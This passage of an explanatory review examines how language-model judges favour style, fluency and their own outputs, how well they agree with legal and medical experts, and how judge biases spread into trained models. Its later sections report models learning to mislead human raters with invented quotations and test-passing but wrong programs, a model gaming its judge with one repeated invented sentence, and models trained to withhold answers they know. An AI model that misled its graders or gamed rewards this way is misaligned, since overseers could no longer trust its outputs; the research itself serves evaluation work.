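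Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to questions it got right only some of the time. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on the original set to 44.8% on this one, while GPT-4o's fell from 56.6% to 53.9%. Each judge did worse than the other on the questions it answered unreliably itself. The cause could be missing knowledge or a tendency to find its own mistakes convincing. The two sets also have different mixes of subjects, which may have affected the scores.

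More reasoning helps judges with some errors more than others. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 69% on reasoning puzzles at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 90% at its highest, but its score on knowledge questions rose only from 63% to 68%. A judge can find a faulty deduction by working through the steps, but if it doesn't know a fact, thinking longer may not help.

The best models have since become much better at JudgeBench. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Kimi K3, an open model from 2026, scored 93.5% on a sample of JudgeBench pairs. The link between knowledge and judging may still hold for newer judges, but testing it now requires harder questions.

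Weaker judges also tend to accept too many wrong answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested judges on short factual questions, such as which monarchs belonged to the House of Tudor. As the quality of the judge declined, its ability to recognise wrong answers fell quickly, while correct answers remained easier to judge. Even two of the better judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, caught only 34% and 23% of incomplete answers, respectively, though they caught most answers that named the wrong person or thing.

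Judges do far better when given the relevant facts. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge that received the correct answers to factual questions agreed with a human annotator on at least 98% of the sampled replies. This fits the idea that judges mainly lack knowledge. But the instructions asked only about correctness, so the judge had no reason to weigh anything else, and the result doesn't separate detecting errors from discounting them.

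Sometimes a judge has the relevant knowledge, but the question doesn't elicit it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, judges rated explanations of why a request had failed. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. The probability that a randomly chosen explanation with useful advice got a higher rating than one without it was 0.56 to 0.62, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

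Some of the high ratings were fair, because a stated reason can be true even if fixing that one problem would not get the request approved. But one judge scored 0.97 when asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. It could evidently find the flaw in the advice, but a general question about correctness did not prompt it to check.

### Preferences learned from people

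Judges may learn their preference for style from human ratings. Developers train many chat models partly on these ratings, and crowd raters give factual errors little weight.

A judge could even exaggerate the preferences it learns. If 57% of people prefer the formatted version of an answer, as in Soumik's small human check, a judge that has learned this and always picks the more popular version will choose the formatted one every time. This might explain why Soumik's judges favoured formatting more strongly than his human readers.

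The labels in a model's training data affect whether it learns to reward or penalize longer answers. Cao and colleagues found that longer answers tended to win in Nectar, a dataset labeled with AI preferences, but tended to lose in one whose labels came from benchmark results.

JudgeBench offers only an indirect test of whether training on preferences makes a judge worse at finding errors. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on preference data scored 62.3%, against 40.9% for Llama 3.1 8B as a prompted judge. Tan and colleagues read this as a large gain, but a reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect it, and it would score 50% by guessing. By the formula above, the reward model identified about 25% of the correct answers, and the prompted judge about 21% if it guessed by flipping coins. On that assumption, the preference training made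 little difference. A direct test would compare the same model's judgments before and after preference training, on pairs where style and correctness conflict.

### Predictable text

Judges may also favour text that they find easy to predict. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word, or piece of a word, and perplexity measures how poorly it predicts a passage of N such pieces:

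perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p_i),

where p_i is the probability of the i-th piece given everything before it. Conventional, fluent writing usually has low perplexity, while misspellings and odd grammar raise it.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries that experts had already scored. GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more than the experts did. It also tended to rate summaries higher when the original article had low perplexity, which the experts did not. The second pattern is hard to explain as a response to good writing, because an article's predictability isn't a merit of its summary.

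*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found the same tendency in most of the judges it tested, and more strongly than in people. It suggests that judges favour their own answers because those answers are predictable to them. The study left out GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

This could explain why many small language errors lower an answer's score more than one false statement does. Suppose that in an answer of 100 pieces, a mistake replaces an expected piece with one about 150 times less likely. One such mistake raises the perplexity by about 5%, and five raise it by about 28%, whether the mistakes are in spelling or facts. A judge that relied only on perplexity would count surprising words regardless of their importance.

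A preference for predictable text can also favour the correct answer, because a model that has learned a fact well should assign a lower probability to a false version of it. The preference does harm when the model hasn't learned the fact, or when the false claim repeats a common misconception.

The evidence is also correlational, and Stureborg and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-3, although the judge was GPT-4. *Fairness or Fluency?* describes a more direct test, for judges that seem to favour answers in certain languages. It measures perplexity with the judge itself and compares it with how strongly the judge prefers one answer to the other.

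### Explanations that follow the verdict

A judge's explanation may not show whether the judge noticed an error, because a judge can write an explanation to fit a verdict that it reached for other reasons.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five small open models as judges. Most of the pairs they used were two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither was meaningfully better. They labeled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarizing program, then swapped the labels. Even when a model's verdict stayed the same, its explanation changed substantially. A sizeable share of the explanations from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B leaned toward the false labels, but the other three models' explanations rarely did.

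In another test, the judges first received false labels and then the true ones. With a simple prompt, they changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries stayed the same. The summaries were nearly identical, which gave the judges little reason to keep their first choice, so these rates would probably be lower if one summary contained a clear error. The study also reports no confidence intervals, and larger judges may behave differently.

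A judge's explanation is poor evidence of whether it noticed an error. If a judge picks a false answer and praises its accuracy, it may have missed the error, or it may have chosen the answer for its tone and added the praise afterwards. A judge may also recognise an error without mentioning it.

### Inside the judge

Researchers can also examine a judge's internal calculations. Each layer of a language model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues compared a judge's hidden states when it graded the same answer with and without a superficial cue.

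Four of the seven kinds of cue studied left the answer unchanged. For example, a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered Llama 3.1 8B's grade by an average of 1.56 points out of 10, and a statement that the answer "has been carefully revised" raised it by about 0.8. Because the answer was the same each time, a missed error can't explain these changes. The judge was giving weight to the added text. That may be partly reasonable for the reviewers' opinions, which could be real evidence, but a claim of careful revision is easy to make whether or not it is true.

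In three open models, the cues shifted the hidden state in consistent directions. Xu and colleagues estimated such a direction, v, from cases where the grade had changed markedly, and then added it to the hidden state h while the judge was grading an answer:

h′ = h + α × v.

A positive α caused answers without any cue to be graded as if the cue were present, and a negative α restored answers with the cue to roughly their original grades. Random directions of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect. The directions also helped to predict which cues would lower a grade by at least a point. On three test sets not used to find the directions, the prediction ranked a randomly chosen affected case above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that saw only the text.

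These results show that changing the hidden state along such a direction is enough to change a grade. Xu and colleagues don't claim that judges normally produce biased grades in this way. Their seven cues didn't include bad grammar or factual errors, so the study doesn't show what happens when a judge prefers a polished wrong answer. The same method could test this by comparing the judge's hidden states for true and false versions of an answer that receive the same verdict. A consistent difference would suggest that the judge had detected the error and given it little weight, although a hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't use.

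## How well do language model judges agree with experts in law and medicine?

Agreement ranges from close to very poor, even when the same model is the judge and has a reference answer. GPT-4o agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers about Korean fire-safety law. But it gave 85 to 90 out of 100 to three Polish legal judgments that the official examiners had failed. None of the legal studies in this section varied style, so they measure how much the judge disagrees with people but do little to explain why.

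### Marks that are too high

The exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, requires candidates to write a full judgment on a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the 2025 exam, and the official committee graded their judgments. GPT-4o then graded the same judgments using the committee's criteria and a 12-point answer key. The pass mark was 50.

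| Judgment written by | Substance (of 90): examiners / GPT-4o | Language (of 10): examiners / GPT-4o | Total: examiners / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 / 80 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 / 82 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 11B, a small Polish model | 5 / 77 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

Almost all of the gap between the examiners' scores and GPT-4o's is in the marks for substance. The examiners gave all three judgments 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each 28.

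GPT-4o's written feedback suggests that it missed some errors and discounted others. Claude's judgment cited articles that don't exist, yet GPT-4o described the provisions as "correctly referenced". GPT-4o pointed out that Bielik's judgment relied on the wrong paragraph of Article 107, but called this a minor discrepancy and deducted only two points. The examiners thought Bielik had misidentified the central legal issue.

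The examiners knew that language models had written the judgments, which may have led them to grade more harshly, though probably not by enough to account for gaps of 51 to 77 points. They said the texts were so much worse than human candidates' work that knowing this made no difference. A blind comparison was impossible because the law barred the researchers from seeing the exam questions early.

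Despite these gaps, the two sets of totals correlate at 0.80, because Bielik comes last in both. Three texts are far too few for a meaningful correlation, but the example shows that a judge can correlate well with experts and still pass every answer they would fail.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Among the studies that compared judges with people, agreement with experts was often moderate to strong, but it varied substantially between tasks such as checking diagnostic reasoning, clinical notes and answers to patients. The studies also used different measures, including rates of agreement, Cohen's kappa and correlations, and a correlation can be high even when a judge marks everything too high. Researchers may also be more willing to publish a comparison when the agreement is good.

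Medical answers also have to be complete and safe for the particular patient. An answer that recommends a suitable drug but omits a dangerous interaction may contain no false statement. The judges that Thakur and colleagues tested often failed to detect incomplete answers, even to short factual questions, so judges that usually agree with experts on medical facts may agree with them less often about omissions.

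Some language model judges don't inflate marks. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks that 26 language model judges and three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council gave the same 15 essays from a mock bar exam. All of them had the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer. The three examiners' average marks were 4.7, 6.3 and 6.3 out of 10, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro each averaged between 5.9 and 6.2. The examiners were divided over three of the essays. On ten of the other 12, the average mark from these three models was within a point of the examiners' average, and on the remaining two it was more than two points higher.

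### Passing wrong answers and rejecting right ones

A judge that makes few mistakes overall may still accept wrong answers much more often than it rejects right ones, or the reverse. For *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions about fire-safety rules and the official replies from South Korea's National Fire Agency. Language models answered the questions, and GPT-4o marked each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the official reply.

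To check these marks, two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's own answers. They were not legal specialists, so the expertise in this comparison comes from the official replies, which they had in front of them along with the relevant legal texts. They agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.88. This table gives each outcome as a share of all the answers they checked:

| | Human raters: correct | Human raters: incorrect | Total |
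|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge and the raters agreed on 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3% of the answers. The remaining 11.7% was very unevenly divided:

- Wrong answers that the judge passed: 0.9 / 28.0 = 3.2%
- Right answers that the judge rejected: 10.8 / 72.0 = 15.0%

The judge was therefore nearly five times as likely to reject a right answer as to pass a wrong one. It marked 62% of the model's answers as right, compared with 72% for the raters. The kappa between the judge and the raters works out to about 0.74, lower than the 0.88 between the two raters. The paper doesn't give the number of answers checked. If it was 200, for example, the 3.2% would mean that the judge passed about two wrong answers.

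Whether a user can trust an answer that the judge has passed also depends on how often the model is right. Here, only 0.9 / 62.1, or 1.4%, of the passed answers were wrong. Suppose the same judge graded a weaker model that is right only 25% of the time, and its two error rates stayed the same. The share of passed answers that were wrong would then be

(0.75 × 0.032) / (0.75 × 0.032 + 0.25 × 0.85) ≈ 10%.

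In some of the disputed cases, it is debatable whether the judge or the raters were right. One user asked whether fire detectors could be omitted from any part of an open-air vehicle ramp. The official reply named one exemption that might apply and recommended consulting the local fire station, while GPT-4o listed eight kinds of exempt place. The judge rejected GPT-4o's answer and the raters accepted it, although a stricter reader might object that GPT-4o didn't identify which exemption applies to the ramp. Chae and colleagues report that the judge rejected correct answers mostly when the official reply was brief and the model had added detail.

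The 88.3% applies only to marking answers as correct or incorrect. Chae and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose between each model's answer and the official reply, and these preferences hardly followed correctness. The table shows what happened when two models received the relevant legal texts instead of answering from memory:

| Model answering | Marked correct: from memory / with legal texts | Preferred to official reply: from memory / with legal texts |
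|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.5% / 59.0% | 16.0% / 17.5% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 14.0% / 47.3% | 15.1% / 13.5% |

Low preference rates are understandable, since a correct answer won't necessarily be preferred to an official reply that is also correct. But if correctness had strongly influenced the choice, a model that was right two or three times as often should have been preferred more often.

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) were concerned with the opposite problem, excessive generosity, in *LEXAM*. Their dataset contains 2,841 open questions from law exams at the University of Zurich, with reference answers written by professors. GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 each grade an answer, and the lowest of the three marks counts. This limits the effect of one judge being too generous, for example toward an answer from its own model family.

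Fan and colleagues report that GPT-4o and some combinations of judges outperformed human graders on the Alternative Annotator Test. The test leaves out one human grader at a time and compares how closely the judge and the omitted grader each match the remaining graders. A judge can therefore pass by sharing the graders' mistakes, although legal training and a professor's reference answer should make such mistakes less common than among crowd raters.

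Taking the lowest mark helps with lenient judges but can hurt with strict ones. Suppose three judges make independent errors, and an answer passes only if all three pass it. If each judge passes 60% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones, together they pass 22% of wrong answers (0.6³) and reject 6% of right ones (1 − 0.98³). Three judges with the Korean judge's error rates would pass almost no wrong answers but would reject 39% of right ones (1 − 0.85³). Real judges share some of their errors, so both effects would be smaller.

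### When the examiners disagree

Comparing a judge with experts is harder when the experts disagree. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement within each group of graders using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative when graders disagree more than chance would predict.

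The 15 essays came from five candidates, who each answered three questions. On two of the questions, alpha was 0.75 for both the examiners and the three leading judges. On the third, it was −0.34 for the examiners and 0.68 for the judges. These values are imprecise because there are so few essays. Across all 15 essays, the confidence interval for the examiners' alpha is −0.09 to 0.71.

The dispute concerned three essays that reached the right conclusion without naming Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code. This section protects people who deal with a company in good faith, and it is decisive in the reference answer. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if the reasoning is good. The rules include no guidance on how to grade an essay that leaves out a decisive section.

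| Grader | First essay | Second essay | Third essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The three leading judges mentioned the missing section in every explanation, so they had detected the omission but, unlike examiner A, graded it as a moderate fault. Of the 26 judges, 22 gave these essays an average of at least 5, and none consistently graded them as strictly as A did. The rules allow both readings, so the two-to-one split among the examiners doesn't settle which is right. But a developer who picked the judge closest to the examiners' average would tend to reject any judge that graded the omission as A did.

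Some smaller models graded poorly for other reasons. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks for a correct conclusion even when its own explanation described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5.

Eight of the judges had also taken the exam. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that a model's exam result doesn't predict how it will behave as a judge. However, they measured how much more closely each judge agreed with examiners B and C than with examiner A, which doesn't show how well it graded. The three models with the best exam results were also the three best judges when ranked by their average correlation with all three examiners. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 0.68, 0.64 and 0.57, while the other five ranged from 0.27 to 0.55.

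This is weak evidence, since it comes from eight models and 15 essays, three of which Claude Opus 4.6 had written itself. But it fits earlier results from JudgeBench, where models that solved more questions were generally better judges. In the Thai study, the link appeared even though every judge had a reference answer.

### What separates the good results from the bad

A reference answer doesn't guarantee that a judge will agree with experts, because the judges in all four legal studies had one. The difference between the Polish and Korean results can't be due to the strength of the judge, since both studies used GPT-4o.

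The size of the task probably affects how well the judge agrees with experts. The Korean official replies were usually a few sentences long, and GPT-4o only had to decide whether an answer matched them. In the Polish exam, it had to mark whole judgments, one of them over 3,500 words long, on eight criteria. A short answer key can give the correct provisions but can't list every false one a model might invent. A judge that can't look up the law may then accept a false citation, much as Yin and colleagues' judges accepted invented research.

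The scoring instructions also differed. The Polish criteria described what to assess and set a maximum mark for each part, but didn't specify deductions for particular mistakes, so GPT-4o could identify the problem with Article 107 and still award 28 out of 30. The Thai rules set a range of marks for each combination of conclusion and reasoning. For LEXam, two researchers with doctoral-level legal training tested and revised the judge's instructions on answers from a variety of courses. They found it hard to set the right penalties, and told the judge to penalise invented or incorrect citations.

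Measured agreement also depends on the mix of good and bad answers. All three Polish judgments were failures, so a judge that gave 85 to 90 to everything would seem very inaccurate on them but fairly accurate on a set of excellent judgments. The exam included no good judgment, so it can't show whether GPT-4o would have scored one higher. In the Korean sample, a judge that passed every answer would have agreed with the raters 72% of the time.

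These studies differ in all of these ways at once, and also in language and in who graded the answers, so they can't show how much each factor contributes. Measuring that would take experiments that change only one factor, such as the reference answer.

### Style or only disagreement?

Karp and colleagues believe that GPT-4o overvalued style and length, but its marks fit this explanation poorly. The Polish examiners did find some of the texts deceptive, and they remarked that GPT-4.1's judgment looked legitimate until read carefully, but these comments describe the first impressions of human readers.

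Language counted for only 10 of the 100 points, so generous marks for language alone can't explain the gap. Good writing could still have raised the marks for substance by creating a favourable impression, but then we would expect the best-written judgment to gain the most. GPT-4o's total exceeded the examiners' by 51 points for GPT-4.1's judgment, the most convincing imitation of a real ruling, and by 77 points for Bielik's. The examiners found Bielik's text too terse to understand, while GPT-4o described parts of it as verbose. This comparison is not decisive, because Bielik's lower score from the examiners left more room for inflation. Still, general leniency would produce much the same marks.

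Length explains little either. Claude's judgment was the longest and got GPT-4o's highest mark, but only by two points.

The Korean results show no sign that the judge preferred elaborate answers, since it tended to reject correct answers with more detail than the official reply. Tone or formatting could still have an effect, as Chae and colleagues didn't vary either. In the Thai essays, the examiners disagreed partly about what counts as substance. The first disputed essay explained the role of good faith but left out the section number. Examiner A treated the missing number as a fatal gap in the legal argument, while examiner B thought the point was implicit.

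Li and colleagues warn in their healthcare review that model judges may "overvalue fluent but weak reasoning". They list this among the biases a study should guard against, along with preferences for longer answers, the first answer in a pair and the output of related models. Their warning is a reason to test for a style effect, but it does not measure one.

Researchers could measure it by preparing legal judgments in the same four versions as the answers about boiling water and having specialists confirm that the style changes did not alter the legal content. Ji and colleagues' experiments on research ideas came closer to this design because they changed style and substance separately.

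## What does a model learn from a judge that rewards style?

A model learns a judge's stylistic preferences more readily than the judge's knowledge of particular facts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models in 814 runs with graders of different quality. A grader's knowledge of which answers were right corrected about one answer in a hundred on new questions. But in all eight runs where the grader rewarded long answers, the models wrote longer answers to new questions.

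### How a small preference grows

When a judge picks one of several answers from a model, its preference for a style can change which answers users see. Suppose a quarter of the model's answers have headings and bullets, and the judge can't tell which of eight answers is the most accurate, so it picks a formatted one whenever there is one. The chance that at least one of the eight is formatted is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. About 90% of the answers users see are therefore formatted, compared with 25% of those the model writes. The increase would be smaller if the judge's scores also varied for other reasons.

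Selection alone leaves the model unchanged. The taste enters the model when a developer trains it to imitate the selected answers, then has it write new ones and repeats the process. Suppose the judge picks the formatted answer in 57% of the pairs where only one answer is formatted, as often as Soumik's two human readers did. If a share p of the answers is formatted, and the model learns to reproduce the winners exactly, the share in the next round is

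p′ = p + 0.14 × p × (1 − p),

where 0.14 is the difference between 57% and 43%. Starting from 50%, the share reaches 81% after ten rounds and 95% after twenty. If the judge chose at random, the expected share would stay at 50%. Real training doesn't copy the winners exactly, so the number of rounds is only illustrative.

Random errors tend to cancel, so their total effect grows more slowly than that of a consistent preference. If a judge prefers formatted answers to plain ones 57% of the time, formatting wins 7 more of 100 comparisons than it would in an even split, and chance alone typically shifts the count by 5. In 10,000 comparisons, the preference adds 700 wins and chance typically shifts the count by only 50.

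Reinforcement learning can enlarge a preference further. Yue and Vance used a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to the same question and a grader scores each one. The method then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + 0.0001).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose eight answers make the same claims, and the judge gives 7.1 to the four with bullets and 7.0 to the four without. The mean is 7.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are about +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the judge had given 10 to the answers with bullets and 1 to those without.

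If one of the plain answers contains an error and the judge gives it a 2, the standard deviation rises to about 1.7, and the gap in advantage between the bulleted answers and the other plain ones shrinks from 2 to 0.06. Style therefore influences training most when the judge detects no other difference between the answers, including when it misses an error.

### What carried over to new questions

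Yue and Vance trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer the grader accepted received a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. In each run, they trained the model on 750 questions from one of three public collections, then tested it on about 750 others.

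The graders included an answer key, five reference-free judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, a much stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and a small judge that saw the reference answer. Yue and Vance also built artificial graders with errors in known places. At their normal settings, the small judges accepted many wrong answers, and the models trained on their grades rarely learned to abstain. So Yue and Vance also ran stricter versions, which accepted only the 50% or 35% of answers that the judge rated most likely to be correct.

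To find out what the models had learned from the graders' knowledge, Yue and Vance compared them with a rule that needed no training. They sampled 32 answers to each new question from the untrained model and abstained on the questions where the fewest samples agreed, matching the trained model's abstention rate. On a scale from 0 to 100, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Models trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and models trained with the judge that had reference answers scored 1.0 above, but neither of these gains was statistically distinguishable from zero.

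Training with these three graders turned 1.5 to 2.0 answers per hundred from wrong to right and 1.1 to 1.5 from right to wrong. Some of these changes did not come from the graders' knowledge, because they also happened when a model was its own grader and was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of the answers it had sampled before training. After subtracting that effect, the graders' knowledge accounted for a gain of 0.4 to 1.2 answers per hundred.

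Yue and Vance explain that training with a reward can only select among answers the model already gives, and that the grader isn't available when the model answers a new question. Learning that an answer about one film was wrong may teach the model nothing about the next film, but it can apply a lesson about length to any question.

The next table shows how much of each effect carried over to new questions. A value of 1 means the effect was as large as on the training questions, and 0 means it disappeared.

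| What the grader did | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary rule | 0.01 |
| Accepted wrong answers that the other judges did not | 0.09 |
| Rejected right answers, as a strict judge | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepted most wrong answers of five words or more | 0.67 |
| Rejected most right answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

The grader that rewarded length always accepted right answers, but it also accepted 80% of wrong answers that were at least five words long. Of the graders in the study, it comes closest to a judge that accepts wrong answers because of their style. The habit of writing long answers carried over to new questions, but the specific wrong answers a judge had accepted mostly did not.

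The new habit sometimes helped. When OLMo-2-13B, one of the small judges, trained Llama on one collection of questions, Llama began to answer in full sentences, and its answers doubled in length. Among the questions Llama had got wrong before training and still answered afterward, about a third of the new answers were right, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. Yue and Vance read 14 of these answers. Most simply corrected a year or a place, but a few counted as right only because the check was lenient. Longer answers are also more likely to contain the expected words.

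A less useful form of answer can spread just as easily. In a run with a different small model, Yue and Vance removed the penalty that normally keeps a model close to its untrained version. After training, the model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

### How a judge's doubts spread

A model can also distinguish kinds of question, so a judge's uncertainty about one kind can spread in the same way. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states on Yue and Vance's list, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. After training with the strictest version of a small judge, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama answered "I don't know" when asked about 98% of them, but it still answered almost every question about present-day countries.

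None of the listed questions appeared in training. Of the 750 training questions, 17 were about the capital of a former state, and Llama got 12 of these right. The judge rejected 11 of the 12. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving it a 96% probability of being correct, because at this setting it accepted only answers that it rated above 98%.

To test whether these twelve verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changed only how many of the twelve it rejected. The table shows the share of known former-state capitals that each model then refused to give:

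| Rejected, of the 12 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of two runs, which sometimes differed widely. When none of the twelve answers was rejected, one Llama run refused 9% of the capitals and the other 54%. The effect also appeared with a grader about as lenient as the answer key. Rejecting the twelve answers raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%, with three runs at each setting.

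The models still knew the capitals. When Yue and Vance prevented them from saying "I don't know", the models trained by the strictest judges gave the right capital for 95% (Llama) and 90% (Qwen) of the former states they had refused. Ordinary monitoring would not detect the loss, because the judges mainly changed which questions the models refused. The strict judges' models withheld 25.5 known answers per hundred new questions, compared with 26.6 for models that abstained equally often but whose grader had rejected right answers at random.

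Training turned the judges' tendency to reject some correct answers into something close to a rule in Llama about which questions to refuse. At the strictest setting, OLMo-2-13B rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama models trained with this judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. At a more lenient setting, the same judge rejected 44% of the correct answers about former states, and the models trained with it refused only 7% of those questions, so training can also weaken a judge's tendency.

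The rewards help to explain this. If a grader accepts 45% of a model's answers to a kind of question, always answering earns 0.45 on average and always abstaining earns 0.5. At 55%, answering earns more. So a small difference in the grader can reverse the best policy for the whole category. This is only a rough guide, because rejecting four of the twelve answers was enough to make Llama refuse most former-state capitals. A preference for style may be even harder to contain, since a model can usually add a bullet without losing the reward for a correct answer.

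The experiment also shows that random errors cancel only when they are equally common in both directions. On one collection of questions, the answer key was worded so strictly that it rejected 37% to 39% of right answers, across all kinds of questions. With this key, Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs produced a model that answered "I don't know" to everything.

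Models trained with better-informed graders did not stop answering a whole category of questions. Those trained with Sonnet refused none of the capitals they knew, and those trained with the answer key refused almost none. Models trained on their own majority answers refused about one in ten. This method needs no judge, and its average score was within 0.2 points of the answer key's. It did worse for Qwen on one collection, where the model's samples often agreed on wrong answers.

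These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and questions that can be answered in a few words. Yue and Vance found the same patterns in three smaller models, though the judges' doubts spread more weakly. They did not test how such doubts spread in longer, open-ended answers. They deliberately rewarded only one aspect of form, length, so we can only guess whether tone, formatting or grammar would spread as easily. Sonnet also helped decide which answers were right, although people agreed with it on 93% of the items they checked.

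### When neither the grader nor the model can check

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes people's ability to spot a model's wrong answers. In RLHF, a model earns rewards that imitate human verdicts. They trained one model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long stories and argue for each answer, and another to write programs.

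The story task used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on public votes on Chatbot Arena. The programming model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Wen and colleagues then recruited 45 expert raters: 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the story, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

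| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before / after | Wrong answers accepted, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. The raters put in no less effort, since they used the full three minutes for the stories and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

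The trained models learned more than style. Their arguments were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read but passed the tests that raters wrote. One program passed every test its rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

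*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the original paper's code and found that the rewards were more flawed than that paper had disclosed. The reward models for the story task received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it. The model in training received only the beginning of each story, and GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

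Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full text. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text was therefore not the only cause of the original result.

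According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team limited the information deliberately, because human raters can't always read everything either. The rerun covered one of the three settings and had no human raters, so it doesn't show how much the training would have misled people under better conditions. But it undermines the claim that the original experiment represents ordinary training.

The experiment still shows that when the model can't find the right answer and the grader can't recognise it, the reward can only favour answers that sound right. A judge without a reference answer may be in the same position when a question is beyond its knowledge. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, giving the evidence to both the model and the grader let the model earn a higher reward by being correct.

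### Rewarding true claims

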